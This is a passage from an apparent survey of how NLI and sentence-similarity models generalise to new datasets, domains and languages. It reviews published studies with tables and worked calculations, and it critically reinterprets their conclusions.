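| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 / 63.8 | 73.1 / 55.7 | 54.5 / 54.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 / 66.4 | 76.8 / 59.2 | 54.3 / 47.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 / 68.5 | 77.3 / 61.7 | 55.8 / 50.9 |
| BERT | 90.4 / 80.4 | 84.0 / 75.5 | 56.9 / 55.0 |

Accuracy fell in every transfer, by an average of 24.9 points. BERT transferred much better than the other models between SNLI and MNLI, but its accuracy on SICK was only 56.9%, about the same as labelling every pair neutral.

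Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured each drop from the model's score on its own training dataset. By that measure, MNLI-trained models lost less on SNLI (3.6 to 11.1 points) than SNLI-trained models lost on MNLI (14.9 to 30.4), and they concluded that training on several genres helps models generalise. But MNLI is the harder test, which makes the first drop look smaller and the second larger. The result reverses when models are compared on the same test. The MNLI-trained models scored 10 to 22 points below the SNLI-trained ones on SNLI, while the SNLI-trained models scored 9 to 18 points below the MNLI-trained ones on MNLI. The gap was larger on SNLI for all six models, so these results give little support to that conclusion.

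KIM's results show the risk of relying on a single new test. It did best on the word replacements of Glockner and colleagues, but its average drop here was 25.5 points, slightly larger than the overall average.

### Four possible causes of one drop

BERT scored 90.4% on SNLI but only 56.9% on SICK. The drop could have come from new vocabulary, longer premises, a different balance of labels or different labelling rules. Vocabulary and length are unlikely to explain much of it, because SICK's sentences are short and describe the same kinds of scene as SNLI's.

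The effect of label balance has a ceiling. About a third of SNLI pairs are neutral, compared with 57% in SICK, so a model that is weak on neutral pairs will lose accuracy. In the worst case, all of BERT's SNLI errors would be on neutral pairs, which would put its accuracy at about 71% on those and 100% on the rest. With the same accuracy on each label in SICK, it would score

0.57 × 71% + 0.43 × 100% ≈ 84%

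Label balance can therefore account for at most about 7 of the 33.5 points.

Differences in the datasets' labelling rules are a more likely cause. One SICK pair describes a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. The gold label is neutral, since these could be two children. BERT predicted contradiction, which is correct under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis observe that contradiction in SICK is closer to logical contradiction than it is in SNLI.

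But SICK doesn't follow that rule consistently. It labels two dogs walking slowly through a park and two dogs running quickly through a park as neutral, but a woman taking off a cloak and a woman putting one on as a contradiction. BERT also made errors that would be wrong under any such rule, such as labelling "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral. The published examples are a small random sample, so they show that both kinds of error occurred but not how common each was.

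Datasets can also differ in the number of labels, and a test with fewer labels may raise a model's score instead of lowering it. Suppose a model mislabels 100 of 1,000 pairs, and 40 of those errors confuse neutral with contradiction. If a test merges those two labels into "not entailment", the same answers contain 60 errors, and accuracy rises from 90% to 94%.

### Fine-tuning an LLM on one dataset

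LLMs can label pairs from a prompt alone, so researchers can compare the same model before and after fine-tuning on one dataset. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on eleven other datasets. For comparison, they trained several encoders, including DeBERTa-large, on all 550,000 SNLI training pairs.

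Four of the test sets are new here:

- **COPA-NLI** asks which of two causes or effects is likelier. For "The item was packaged in bubble wrap", the hypothesis is that "It was fragile" is a likelier cause than "It was small".
- **INLI** pairs short texts with hypotheses that they either state or only imply. The researchers scored the implied entailments separately from the rest.
- **WANLI** contains pairs that its designers generated with a language model, using difficult MNLI pairs as patterns.

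The table shows accuracy (%), with each LLM's score before and after fine-tuning.

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0 → 92.5 | 82.4 → 92.6 | 93.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0 → 66.0 | 79.7 → 72.7 | 53.2 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 63.9 → 58.1 | 71.5 → 64.1 | 41.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3 → 55.4 | 67.1 → 61.5 | 37.1 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 → 56.2 | 92.3 → 75.8 | 51.4 |
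| INLI, implied | 60.8 → 61.4 | 85.1 → 58.8 | 45.8 |
| WANLI | 64.9 → 60.6 | 65.4 → 62.6 | 61.6 |
| **Average, hard sets** | 64.8 → 59.6 | 76.9 → 65.9 | 48.4 |
| MNLI, matched | 84.6 → 86.9 | 83.2 → 88.3 | 87.8 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 85.1 → 87.2 | 82.5 → 88.5 | 88.0 |
| FEVER | 73.5 → 71.2 | 72.9 → 71.6 | 68.4 |
| SciTail | 84.6 → 72.6 | 72.6 → 73.4 | 74.9 |
| INLI, other | 87.3 → 80.2 | 84.6 → 85.1 | 78.5 |
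| **Average, easier sets** | 83.0 → 79.6 | 79.2 → 81.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning raised both LLMs' accuracy on SNLI and lowered it on the hard sets. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on the hard sets stayed between 59.6% and 59.7% whether it trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 pairs. Choosing the training pairs more carefully recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

A set counts as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. Round 1 of ANLI is in the hard group only because fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 77% to 66%, and including it makes the hard group's loss look larger. If the sets were grouped by its scores before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini would lose 4.0 points on the hard sets and 4.7 on the easier ones, so its loss is not specific to hard material. Gemini's scores did not affect the grouping, so its 11-point fall on the hard sets is better evidence of a difference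 between the groups.

Nearly two-thirds of Gemini's drop comes from COPA-NLI and the implied INLI pairs. In one of the implied pairs, whispers follow Mrs Lopez down the street as she throws an empty crisp packet onto her neglected lawn. The hypothesis is that her neighbours dislike how she neglects her property, and the gold label is entailment. A model that had learned from SNLI to separate what is definitely true from what might be true could reasonably label the pair neutral. Some of Gemini's 26-point drop on these pairs may therefore come from drawing the line between the labels in a new place rather than from losing the ability to see what the text implies.

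Both models clearly improved only on MNLI, whose hypotheses were written in the same way as SNLI's. Fine-tuning may have taught the models how crowd workers write and label such pairs, which would help on MNLI but not elsewhere. When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MNLI pairs instead, it scored 91.4% on the SNLI test set, nearly as high as after training on SNLI. But it scored 50.1% on COPA-NLI, where guessing gets 50%, and 47.1% on the implied INLI pairs.

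The models also answered differently before and after fine-tuning. At first they saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step, but after fine-tuning they gave a label directly. Reasoning can raise accuracy by itself, as LLaMA2-Chat-70B's results on HANS showed, so some of the loss may come from skipping it. The gain on SNLI is harder to explain this way, because the models improved without reasoning.

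By contrast, an earlier study by Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning larger models on 16 examples gave better out-of-distribution accuracy than putting the same 16 examples in the prompt. With so few pairs, a model has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to one dataset. But the two studies also used different models and prompts, so the number of examples may not fully explain the difference.

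### Encoder models compared with LLMs

After training on SNLI, DeBERTa-large and three LLMs score nearly the same on SNLI itself, but the LLMs do better on the hard sets. DeBERTa averaged 48.4% on these sets, compared with 59.5% for Cohere's Command R, 59.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 65.9% for Gemini, even though the LLMs had less than 2% as much SNLI training data. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on generalisation.

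The hard average exaggerates the LLMs' lead over DeBERTa, because half of that average comes from ANLI. Rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI were written to fool RoBERTa-large, which scored only 29.4% and 28.3% on them here. DeBERTa has a similar design and may share some of RoBERTa's weaknesses. Without ANLI, DeBERTa's average rises to 52.9%, while GPT-4o-mini's stays at 59.4% and Gemini's at 65.7%. This reduces their leads over DeBERTa from about 11 and 17 points to about 6 and 13.

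The LLMs have hardly any lead on several datasets. DeBERTa scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on both versions of MNLI, on SciTail and on WANLI, and the two models had almost the same average score on the easier sets. The LLMs' advantage is clearest on pairs that require reading several sentences, judging causes or recognising an unstated implication.

The LLMs' size and much larger amount of pretraining text may both contribute to this advantage. Stacey and colleagues also acknowledge that the LLMs may have seen some of the test sets in pretraining. This would inflate their scores both before and after fine-tuning, and could make the loss from fine-tuning look larger if the fine-tuned models no longer reproduced memorised answers. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using LLMs in practice than for any explanation of why they generalise better.

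### Whether one new dataset can stand for the rest

Researchers often test a model on a single out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset and treat the score as a measure of generalisation. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) checked whether a good result on one OOD dataset predicts good results on others. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 pairs from SNLI or MNLI. During training they repeatedly tested each model on seven other datasets: whichever of SNLI and MNLI it was not trained on, SciTail, HANS, ANLI, RTE, WNLI and PAWS. RTE comes from the PASCAL competitions, WNLI tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Random guessing scores 50% on every dataset.

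OPT 30B and OLMo 2 32B, both trained on SNLI, ranked differently depending on the test dataset. Their scores were similar on SNLI (96.1% for OPT and 98.0% for OLMo) and MNLI (86.0% and 84.1%). But OPT scored much higher on SciTail (76.8% and 60.7%) and much lower on PAWS (49.7% and 69.6%), so a researcher using only one of these two datasets would have reached the opposite conclusion about which model generalises better from a researcher using only the other.

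Simply correlating a model's scores on two OOD sets during training would be misleading, because both tend to rise as the model learns the task. The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy predicts. For an OOD set A, they fitted a function f_A that predicts the model's accuracy on A from its in-distribution accuracy. At each checkpoint t, a saved stage of training, the residual is the difference between the real and predicted scores:

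e_A(t) = s_A(t) − f_A(s_in(t))

They did the same for another set B, and the partial correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two series of residuals:

ρ(A, B) = corr(e_A, e_B)

Suppose a model's in-distribution accuracy at four checkpoints is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Its scores are 57, 58, 63 and 72 on set A and 49, 56, 61 and 64 on set B, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87. A straight-line fit on in-distribution accuracy predicts 55, 60, 65 and 70 for A and 50, 55, 60 and 65 for B. The residuals are +2, −2, −2 and +2 for A and −1, +1, +1 and −1 for B. Their correlation, which is the partial correlation, is −1, so the model does worse than predicted on B whenever it does better than predicted on A.

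Boglioni and colleagues found that the partial correlation between HANS and PAWS scores could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. An unexpectedly good HANS score is therefore not a reliable reason to expect a good PAWS score. A researcher who has tested a new model on only one OOD set cannot tell whether its results on others will be better or worse than its in-distribution accuracy suggests.

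Some of this instability is probably noise. OPT's average accuracy on PAWS stayed between 46% and 51% for every model size and both training sets, which is close to guessing. When a model is guessing, its residuals and the sign of any correlation calculated from them mostly reflect chance. Each model had only three training runs, with at most 128 examples. The reversal between SciTail and PAWS is stronger evidence for using several test sets, because the differences of 16 and 20 points are large compared with the reported variation between runs.

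Accuracy on an OOD set can also be misleading if the set contains the same shortcuts as the training data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on various datasets and by how little they relied on five known shortcuts. It measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The shortcut ranking had a τ of 0.70 with the ranking by accuracy on SQuAD, the models' training dataset. For two of the OOD sets, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, τ was only 0.25 and 0.09, so accuracy on them was a worse guide to shortcut use than in-distribution accuracy.

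Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the OOD datasets to see whether the datasets shared shortcuts. Models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA was among the best datasets for revealing shortcut use in other models, so a dataset with strong shortcuts is not necessarily a poor test. The study did not cover NLI, but shared shortcuts are an obvious concern with SNLI and MNLI, whose hypotheses contain many of the same cues. A model that transfers well between them may be relying on those cues.

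### Scientific text

Fine-tuning data can make a model do badly in a specialised field, though technical vocabulary is often the first explanation that comes to mind. Stacey and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on SciTail, whose hypotheses come from science exam questions, such as the statement that a pH above 7 indicates a base. The model scored 84.6% before fine-tuning, 72.6% after training on SNLI and 85.6% after training on MNLI. The test sentences and the pretrained model were the same each time, so something about SNLI caused the 12-point fall, which scientific vocabulary alone cannot explain.

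The pH pair also shows how having specialised knowledge, rather than lacking it, can cause an error. Its premise is only an instruction to estimate the pH of some unknown substances and record it in a table. The hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from that instruction, so the gold label is neutral. A model that has learned some chemistry may label the pair as entailment because the hypothesis is true, as in the attestation bias described by McKenna and colleagues.

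Lappin reports a 2024 study by Sadat and Caragea, who collected sentence pairs from research papers in five areas of computer science and fine-tuned several encoders on them. The best, RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 77.2, compared with 89.3 for human experts and 79.8 for non-experts. F1 combines the share of pairs given a label that really have it with the share of pairs with that label that are found. Training on one area and testing on another lowered the score by only about two points.

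RoBERTa's 12-point shortfall against the experts was much larger than the drop from changing areas. The shortfall was there even when the training and test pairs came from the same areas, so it mainly reflects limits in what the model learned from the task rather than a failure to transfer. Among people, knowing the field made a similar difference of almost ten points. The five areas of computer science are fairly close to one another, so the small drop between them is weak evidence about a move from captions to clinical notes or contracts, where vocabulary, document length and the rules for valid inference may all change at once.

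### Other languages

XNLI, the standard test of NLI across languages, has 7,500 English pairs that professionals translated into 14 other languages. Researchers commonly fine-tune a multilingual model on English MNLI and attribute its lower accuracy in another language to imperfect transfer between languages. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that part of the drop comes from translation.

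XNLI's translators translated premises and hypotheses separately. If both English sentences contain "couch", the Spanish premise may have "sofá" and the hypothesis "diván". The meaning is nearly the same, but the lexical overlap is lower, so a model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment will predict entailment less often.

The predictions of XLM-R, a model related to RoBERTa and pretrained on 100 languages, fit this explanation. XNLI's pairs are split equally among the three labels. In English, XLM-R labelled 32.4% of the pairs as entailments and 33.2% as neutral. In the other languages, the averages were 27.0% and 37.8%. Adjusting the model's preference for each label to match the true proportions raised its average accuracy over all 15 languages from 81.0% to 82.4%. This adjustment used the test set's labels, so it can help diagnose the problem but isn't a fair way to raise a score.

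Artetxe and colleagues then trained XLM-R on a version of MNLI whose premises and hypotheses had been machine-translated separately into Finnish, which is not one of XNLI's languages. Average accuracy in the 14 languages other than English was higher than with the original English data, at 82.9% rather than 80.4%, and the gap between English and the rest shrank from 10.0 points to 7.3. The Finnish-trained model also beat the English-trained one, by 80.5% to 77.9%, on XNLI pairs that had been machine-translated back into English. For these pairs, training on translated text mattered more than training on English.

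Translated training data could also have helped by making the model better in general. To test this, the researchers had native speakers write 2,490 pairs directly in Spanish, then had the pairs professionally translated into English. On the Spanish originals, XLM-R scored 81.0% after ordinary English training and 81.1% after Finnish training, so the benefit almost disappeared. On the English translations, the scores were 77.5% and 78.3%. After ordinary English training, the model also did better on the Spanish originals than on their English translations, which is hard to explain if accuracy falls because the language changes.

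Training on translated text can lower accuracy on some kinds of examples. The researchers also paraphrased MNLI by translating it into Finnish and back, and trained RoBERTa on the paraphrases. On the English stress tests by Naik and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 80.6% on word overlap and from 59.1% to 67.8% on negation, but fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on antonyms and from 65.7% to 57.2% on numerical reasoning. The paraphrases weakened the link between word overlap and entailment, but machine translation may also have changed some of the exact words and numbers that determine the labels of other pairs.

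Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XNLI overstates the difficulty of transferring models between languages. Their results support this, although most of the gap between Spanish and Swahili remained after the Finnish training. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.9% in Spanish and from 72.8% to 76.5% in Swahili, leaving a gap of more than ten points. Weaker pretraining in Swahili or less faithful translations could explain this gap. Separating the two effects would require sentence pairs written by Swahili speakers, like those the researchers collected in Spanish.

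## Similarity models on new domains

The STS Benchmark takes its sentence pairs from several sources, so researchers can train a similarity model on one source and test it on another. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using two sources of captions, Images and MSRvid (descriptions of videos), and two of news, Headlines and MSRpar (pairs from a paraphrase corpus). They compared older encoders with BERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

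The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. In each cell, the first figure is for a model trained on the same source as the test data, and the second is for one trained on the other source of the same genre. The LSTM is a recurrent network that starts from GloVe word vectors.

| Test source | LSTM | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRvid | 85.6 / 43.1 | 92.4 / 89.5 | 93.9 / 90.5 | 94.9 / 94.3 |
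| Images | 79.8 / 49.0 | 91.8 / 85.8 | 92.8 / 86.8 | 94.2 / 90.4 |
| Headlines | 69.9 / 15.6 | 87.0 / 73.0 | 88.3 / 71.7 | 91.3 / 83.9 |
| MSRpar | 46.7 / 25.4 | 78.8 / 69.9 | 81.6 / 63.6 | 86.8 / 75.5 |

Changing the training source lowered the LSTM's score by 21 to 54 points, but RoBERTa's by only 1 to 11. Hendrycks and colleagues instead measured each drop from the model's score on its own training source, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did for NLI. This understates some of the losses. For example, RoBERTa's drop from MSRpar to Headlines is 2.9 points by their measure, instead of 7.4.

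Pretraining may not fully explain the transformers' results, because the older models were bi-encoders, whereas BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned with the standard procedure for cross-encoders. The amount of pretraining text doesn't explain the difference, since the GloVe vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Increasing model size didn't help either, as BERT-Large lost at least as much performance as BERT-Base on every source, and twice as much on MSRpar.

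None of these tests applied a model trained on captions to news, and all used fairly clean text. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers produced less robust representations than older models on noisy data.

### Clinical and financial text

Specialised text can require knowledge that is rarely needed for captions and headlines. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "Kevin is allergic to pollen" and "Kevin suffers from hay fever", which mean nearly the same thing but share only one word.

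In *Domain Adaptation for Japanese Sentence Embeddings with Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Handa and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on medical text helps. Their test set has 3,670 sentence pairs from Japanese clinical case reports, with similarity scores from 0 to 5. They trained several Japanese BERT models without similarity labels, either on a million Wikipedia sentences or on a clinical dataset about a tenth that size. For the clinical training, a language model replaced the nouns in each sentence, and the BERT models learned to move the altered sentence's embedding away from the original's.

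They also adapted models to a programming course, where the task was to find earlier student questions relevant to a new one. The measure for this task is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r over all queries, where r is the position of the first relevant result. The table shows scores after training on Wikipedia and then after training on text from the relevant field.

| Base model | Clinical similarity (Spearman × 100) | Course questions (mean reciprocal rank) |
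|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-v3 | 79.9 → 83.0 | 0.76 → 0.82 |
| BERT-large | 81.1 → 81.6 | 0.73 → 0.81 |
| BERT-large-v2 | 79.4 → 79.3 | 0.91 → 0.79 |

Only one of the three models improved clearly on clinical text, and its gain is probably an overestimate because Chen and colleagues saved versions at different points in training and kept the one that scored best on the test task itself. The fall from 0.91 to 0.79 on the course test suggests that adaptation can do harm, although that test has only 20 queries.

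Despite the medical vocabulary, two methods scored higher on the clinical pairs than on a general test, a machine-translated STS Benchmark. The Wikipedia-trained BERT-base-v3 scored 79.9 on the clinical pairs and 70.6 on the benchmark, while a simple average of word vectors scored 75.3 and 51.3. Similar clinical sentences may share so many words that a model needs little medical knowledge to rank them. The scoring scale may also not capture details that matter to a doctor. For example, two sentences received a similarity score of 4 even though the durations they gave for an operation and its anaesthesia each differed by about an hour.

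*Semantic similarity estimation for domain specific data using BERT and other techniques* (Prashanth, 2019) found a larger effect on 3,757 pairs of customer questions from the investment company Fidelity. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. On Quora's general questions, InferSent scored 75.9% and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) 82.7%, both above the 72.7% for a program that counts matching characters. On Fidelity's questions, both models scored below the program's 75.3%, with 70.8% for InferSent and 72.9% for USE.

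BERT reached 88.4% after fine-tuning on Fidelity's pairs. Prashanth did not report a score for BERT without fine-tuning, so the study does not show how much of BERT's lead came from the financial examples. Some of BERT's errors are debatable. For example, it matched a question about finding stocks that are easy to borrow with one about knowing whether a stock is hard to borrow. The gold label marks these as different, but one answer could serve both.

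### Adapting a model without labels

Most specialised fields have plenty of text but few scored sentence pairs. Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2021), in *TSDAE*, introduced a way to adapt an embedding model using text alone. The name stands for Transformer-based Sequential Denoising Auto-Encoder, and the method works as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the new field, such as "My laptop loses its wireless connection after every kernel update".
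2. Delete about 60% of its words at random, leaving, for example, "laptop wireless kernel update".
3. Have an encoder such as BERT turn the remaining words into a single vector.
4. Have a second network, the decoder, try to reconstruct the original sentence from that vector.
5. Adjust both networks to make the original words more probable, and repeat with other sentences.

If x₁, …, xₗ are the tokens of the original sentence and x̃ is the damaged version, training maximises

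Σₜ log P(xₜ | x̃)

This decoder receives only the sentence vector, whereas a normal decoder can use a separate representation of every input word. The encoder therefore has to put as much of the meaning as possible into that vector. After training, users discard the decoder and compare the encoder's vectors by cosine similarity.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: ranking 20 candidate questions from the AskUbuntu forum, finding duplicate questions in 12 other forums (CQADupStack), recognising paraphrases on Twitter, and finding related scientific papers by title (SciDocs). The scores are average precision, which is 100 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one.

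| Training | AskUbuntu | CQADupStack | Twitter | SciDocs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no further training | 48.5 | 6.5 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| NLI and STS labels | 54.5 | 12.9 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 52.3 |
| TSDAE on the task's text | 59.4 | 14.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 55.2 |
| TSDAE, then NLI and STS labels | 59.4 | 14.4 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 56.5 |
| Labels from the task itself | 63.8 | 16.3 | 78.7 | 87.9 | 61.6 |

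Training on unlabelled text from the target domain with TSDAE helped more than training on general NLI and STS labels. Combining the two worked best when TSDAE came first. The reverse order averaged 54.2, less than TSDAE alone. Chen and colleagues also got their best clinical score, 84.0, by training on clinical text first and then on Japanese NLI pairs. *Adapting Sentence Transformers for the Aviation Domain* (2023) likewise applies TSDAE to aviation text before ordinary fine-tuning.

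Much of the gain seems to come from training on the new text rather than from TSDAE's design. When Wang and colleagues continued BERT's original fill-in-the-word training on the new text and then trained it on the NLI and STS labels, the average score was 55.9. Adaptation also needs relatively little text, since scores usually stopped improving after about 10,000 sentences. The exception was CQADupStack, whose 12 forums cover very different subjects.

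### What the broad benchmarks test

By 2022, researchers were using embeddings for many purposes but often testing them only on STS. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) therefore assembled the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which covers 58 datasets, 112 languages and eight kinds of task.

| Task | What the embeddings are for | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| STS | Scoring the similarity of two sentences | Spearman correlation |
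| Classification | Training a simple classifier to assign categories | Accuracy |
| Clustering | Grouping texts by topic | V-measure, the agreement with the true groups |
| Pair classification | Recognising duplicates and paraphrases | Average precision |
| Reranking | Ordering a short list of texts for a query | Mean average precision |
| Retrieval | Finding relevant documents in a large collection | nDCG@10, the quality of the top ten results |
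| Bitext mining | Matching sentences with their translations | F1 |
| Summarisation | Scoring machine summaries against human ones | Spearman correlation |

Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection in *MMTEB* to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, including retrieval of computer code and long documents. They built smaller benchmarks from it by repeatedly removing the task whose scores could be predicted best from the remaining tasks. Of the publicly available models they tested, the one that performed best across languages had only 560 million parameters and beat LLMs with billions.

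### Why a high STS score does not carry over

A model's STS score predicts its classification performance fairly well but its retrieval performance poorly. The table shows the Spearman correlation between models' average STS scores and their average scores on three other tasks, calculated from the results Muennighoff and colleagues published for 31 models.

| Task | All 31 models | 26 models scoring above 70 on STS |
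|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Clustering | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first column includes five models that did badly on STS and on most other tasks. Without them, the STS ranking barely predicts retrieval performance. OpenAI's Ada Similarity, for example, scored 78.6 on STS and 18.4 on retrieval, while a simple average of GloVe vectors scored 61.9 and 21.6.

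The choice of training pairs explains part of this. ST5-XXL and GTR-XXL use the same pretrained network, but ST5 was fine-tuned on NLI pairs and GTR on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. ST5 scored higher on STS (82.6 to 78.4) and GTR on retrieval (48.5 to 42.2). Baidya (2026) points out in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* that training on sentences that mean the same thing does not teach a model to place a question near its answer. Baidya also found that models trained for sentence similarity did much worse on retrieval than models trained for retrieval.

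Relevant items are also far rarer in a search than in an STS test. STS datasets contain similar and dissimilar pairs in roughly equal numbers, and the score reflects how well a model orders all of them. In CQADupStack, a question has about one duplicate among 39,000 candidates. If a model scores the duplicate above 99.9% of the others, 39 wrong questions still rank ahead of it, so the duplicate comes 40th and average precision is 1/40, or 2.5%. The same error rate of one comparison in a thousand would barely affect a correlation on STS.

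Wang and colleagues also found that the method that scored higher on STS did not score higher on specialised tasks. SimCSE scored 73.8 on the STS Benchmark, against 47.3 for BERT's fill-in-the-word training, but averaged 50.6 on the four specialised tasks, against 52.9. This comparison is less direct than the one between ST5 and GTR, because the models tested on STS had trained on Wikipedia and those tested on the specialised tasks had trained on each task's own text.

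### When training data overlaps the tests

Public benchmarks lose value if developers train on the same data. USE-large, a larger version of Google's encoder, had trained on data from the same sources as AskUbuntu and CQADupStack. It beat the model trained on NLI and STS labels by 4.8 and 3.0 points on those two tasks, but only by 1.3 on Twitter and 0.8 on SciDocs. The overlap may explain the larger leads, though USE may also be better at forum questions. Wang and colleagues marked the two affected scores in their table.

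MS MARCO is one of MTEB's 15 English retrieval datasets, so GTR had an advantage there. But that advantage alone cannot explain GTR's 6.2-point lead over ST5 in the average score. If the two models had tied on the other 14 datasets, GTR would have needed to lead by about 94 points on MS MARCO.

To limit such overlap, Enevoldsen and colleagues left MS MARCO and Natural Questions, another common training set, out of their second English benchmark. They intend its 41 tasks as a zero-shot test, so models should not have trained on them. But developers can still do so, and comparing a model's scores on public tasks with its scores on similar private ones would be a more direct check.

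Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by using its scores to choose settings or, as Chen and colleagues did, which version of the model to keep. Scores also depend on the evaluation software. *ReverseEOL* (2026), a study of embeddings from LLMs, does not use MTEB's code for STS because the results would be inconsistent with those from the code that most similar studies use. A small difference between scores from two papers may therefore come entirely from the evaluation code.

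### Longer texts and other languages

To represent a text as one vector, many embedding models average the vectors of its tokens, a step known as pooling. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, analyse what happens when a text covers several topics. If a text has k sentences with an average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of C between them, and its vector is the average of theirs, its average distance from its own sentences is

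1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

With ten sentences, this distance is 1 − √0.64 = 0.2 when C = 0.4, but only about 0.05 when C = 0.1. The formula is only an approximation because real models process a whole text at once, but in experiments with the model bge-large, the two distances had a Spearman correlation of 0.88.

Averaging also makes unrelated texts look more alike. Suppose any two sentences in a collection have a cosine of 0.4, close to the average that Gao and colleagues measured for bge-large. If two texts are each the average of five different sentences, their cosine is 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.77. Gao and colleagues argue that variety of content matters more than length, since pooling sentences that say similar things changes little.

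The best training method can differ between languages. In English, supervised SimCSE normally outperforms Sentence-BERT. But when Chen and colleagues trained both on Japanese NLI pairs, using BERT models of the same size, Sentence-BERT averaged 59.7 over eight Japanese similarity tests and SimCSE averaged 55.1. They suggest that SimCSE had too little data, because the Japanese training set is about half the size of the English one. The ranking also varied by test. Sentence-BERT led by 75.3 to 66.9 on JSTS, a Japanese similarity set, but SimCSE led by 75.0 to 65.3 on the Japanese version of SICK.

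### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

Many systems treat two texts as a match if their cosine similarity is above a fixed threshold. A high Spearman correlation on a new domain doesn't guarantee that the threshold still works there. Suppose a developer counts pairs that people score 4 or 5 as matches and chooses a threshold of 0.75 using news sentences. That threshold could misclassify pairs of clinical notes even if the model ranks them well.

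| Human score | Cosine, news | Cosine, clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

In both columns, the model reverses the order of only the pairs that people scored 3 and 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. On news, the threshold accepts only the two matches. On clinical notes, it accepts all six pairs, including four that don't match. This could happen if clinical sentences share so much vocabulary that even unrelated ones have similar embeddings. Raising the threshold to 0.93 would fix the problem without changing the model.

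Replacing the model can cause the same failure. Gao and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between sentences from the same collection was about 0.2 for all-mpnet, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.8 for e5-large, although the three models perform about equally well in practice. With e5-large, a threshold of 0.75 would be below the average score. Finding a suitable threshold usually requires some labelled pairs from the new domain, even if a method such as TSDAE adapted the model without labels.

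## What a similarity score measures

A few labelled pairs from a new domain are enough to reset a threshold, but they do not establish what the score measures. People call two sentences similar for at least four reasons. The sentences may share a topic, like "The shop opens on Sundays" and "The shop is closed on Sundays". They may have the same truth conditions, meaning they are true in exactly the same circumstances, like "The shop is closed only on Sundays" and "Sunday is the one day the shop doesn't open". They may entail each other. Under the strict definition of entailment, this is the same as sharing truth conditions, but the looser PASCAL definition also includes inferences that most readers would make. Most would infer "Ana paid for the meal" from "Ana paid the restaurant bill" and the reverse, although either can be true without the other. The sentences may also serve the same purpose.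 "I forgot my password" and "How do I get back into my account?" should both lead to the same help page, although neither entails the other.

An overall score can mix all of these. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, describe it as a weighted sum of similarities in separate respects:

sim(s₁, s₂) = Σᵢ wᵢ simᵢ(s₁, s₂), with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

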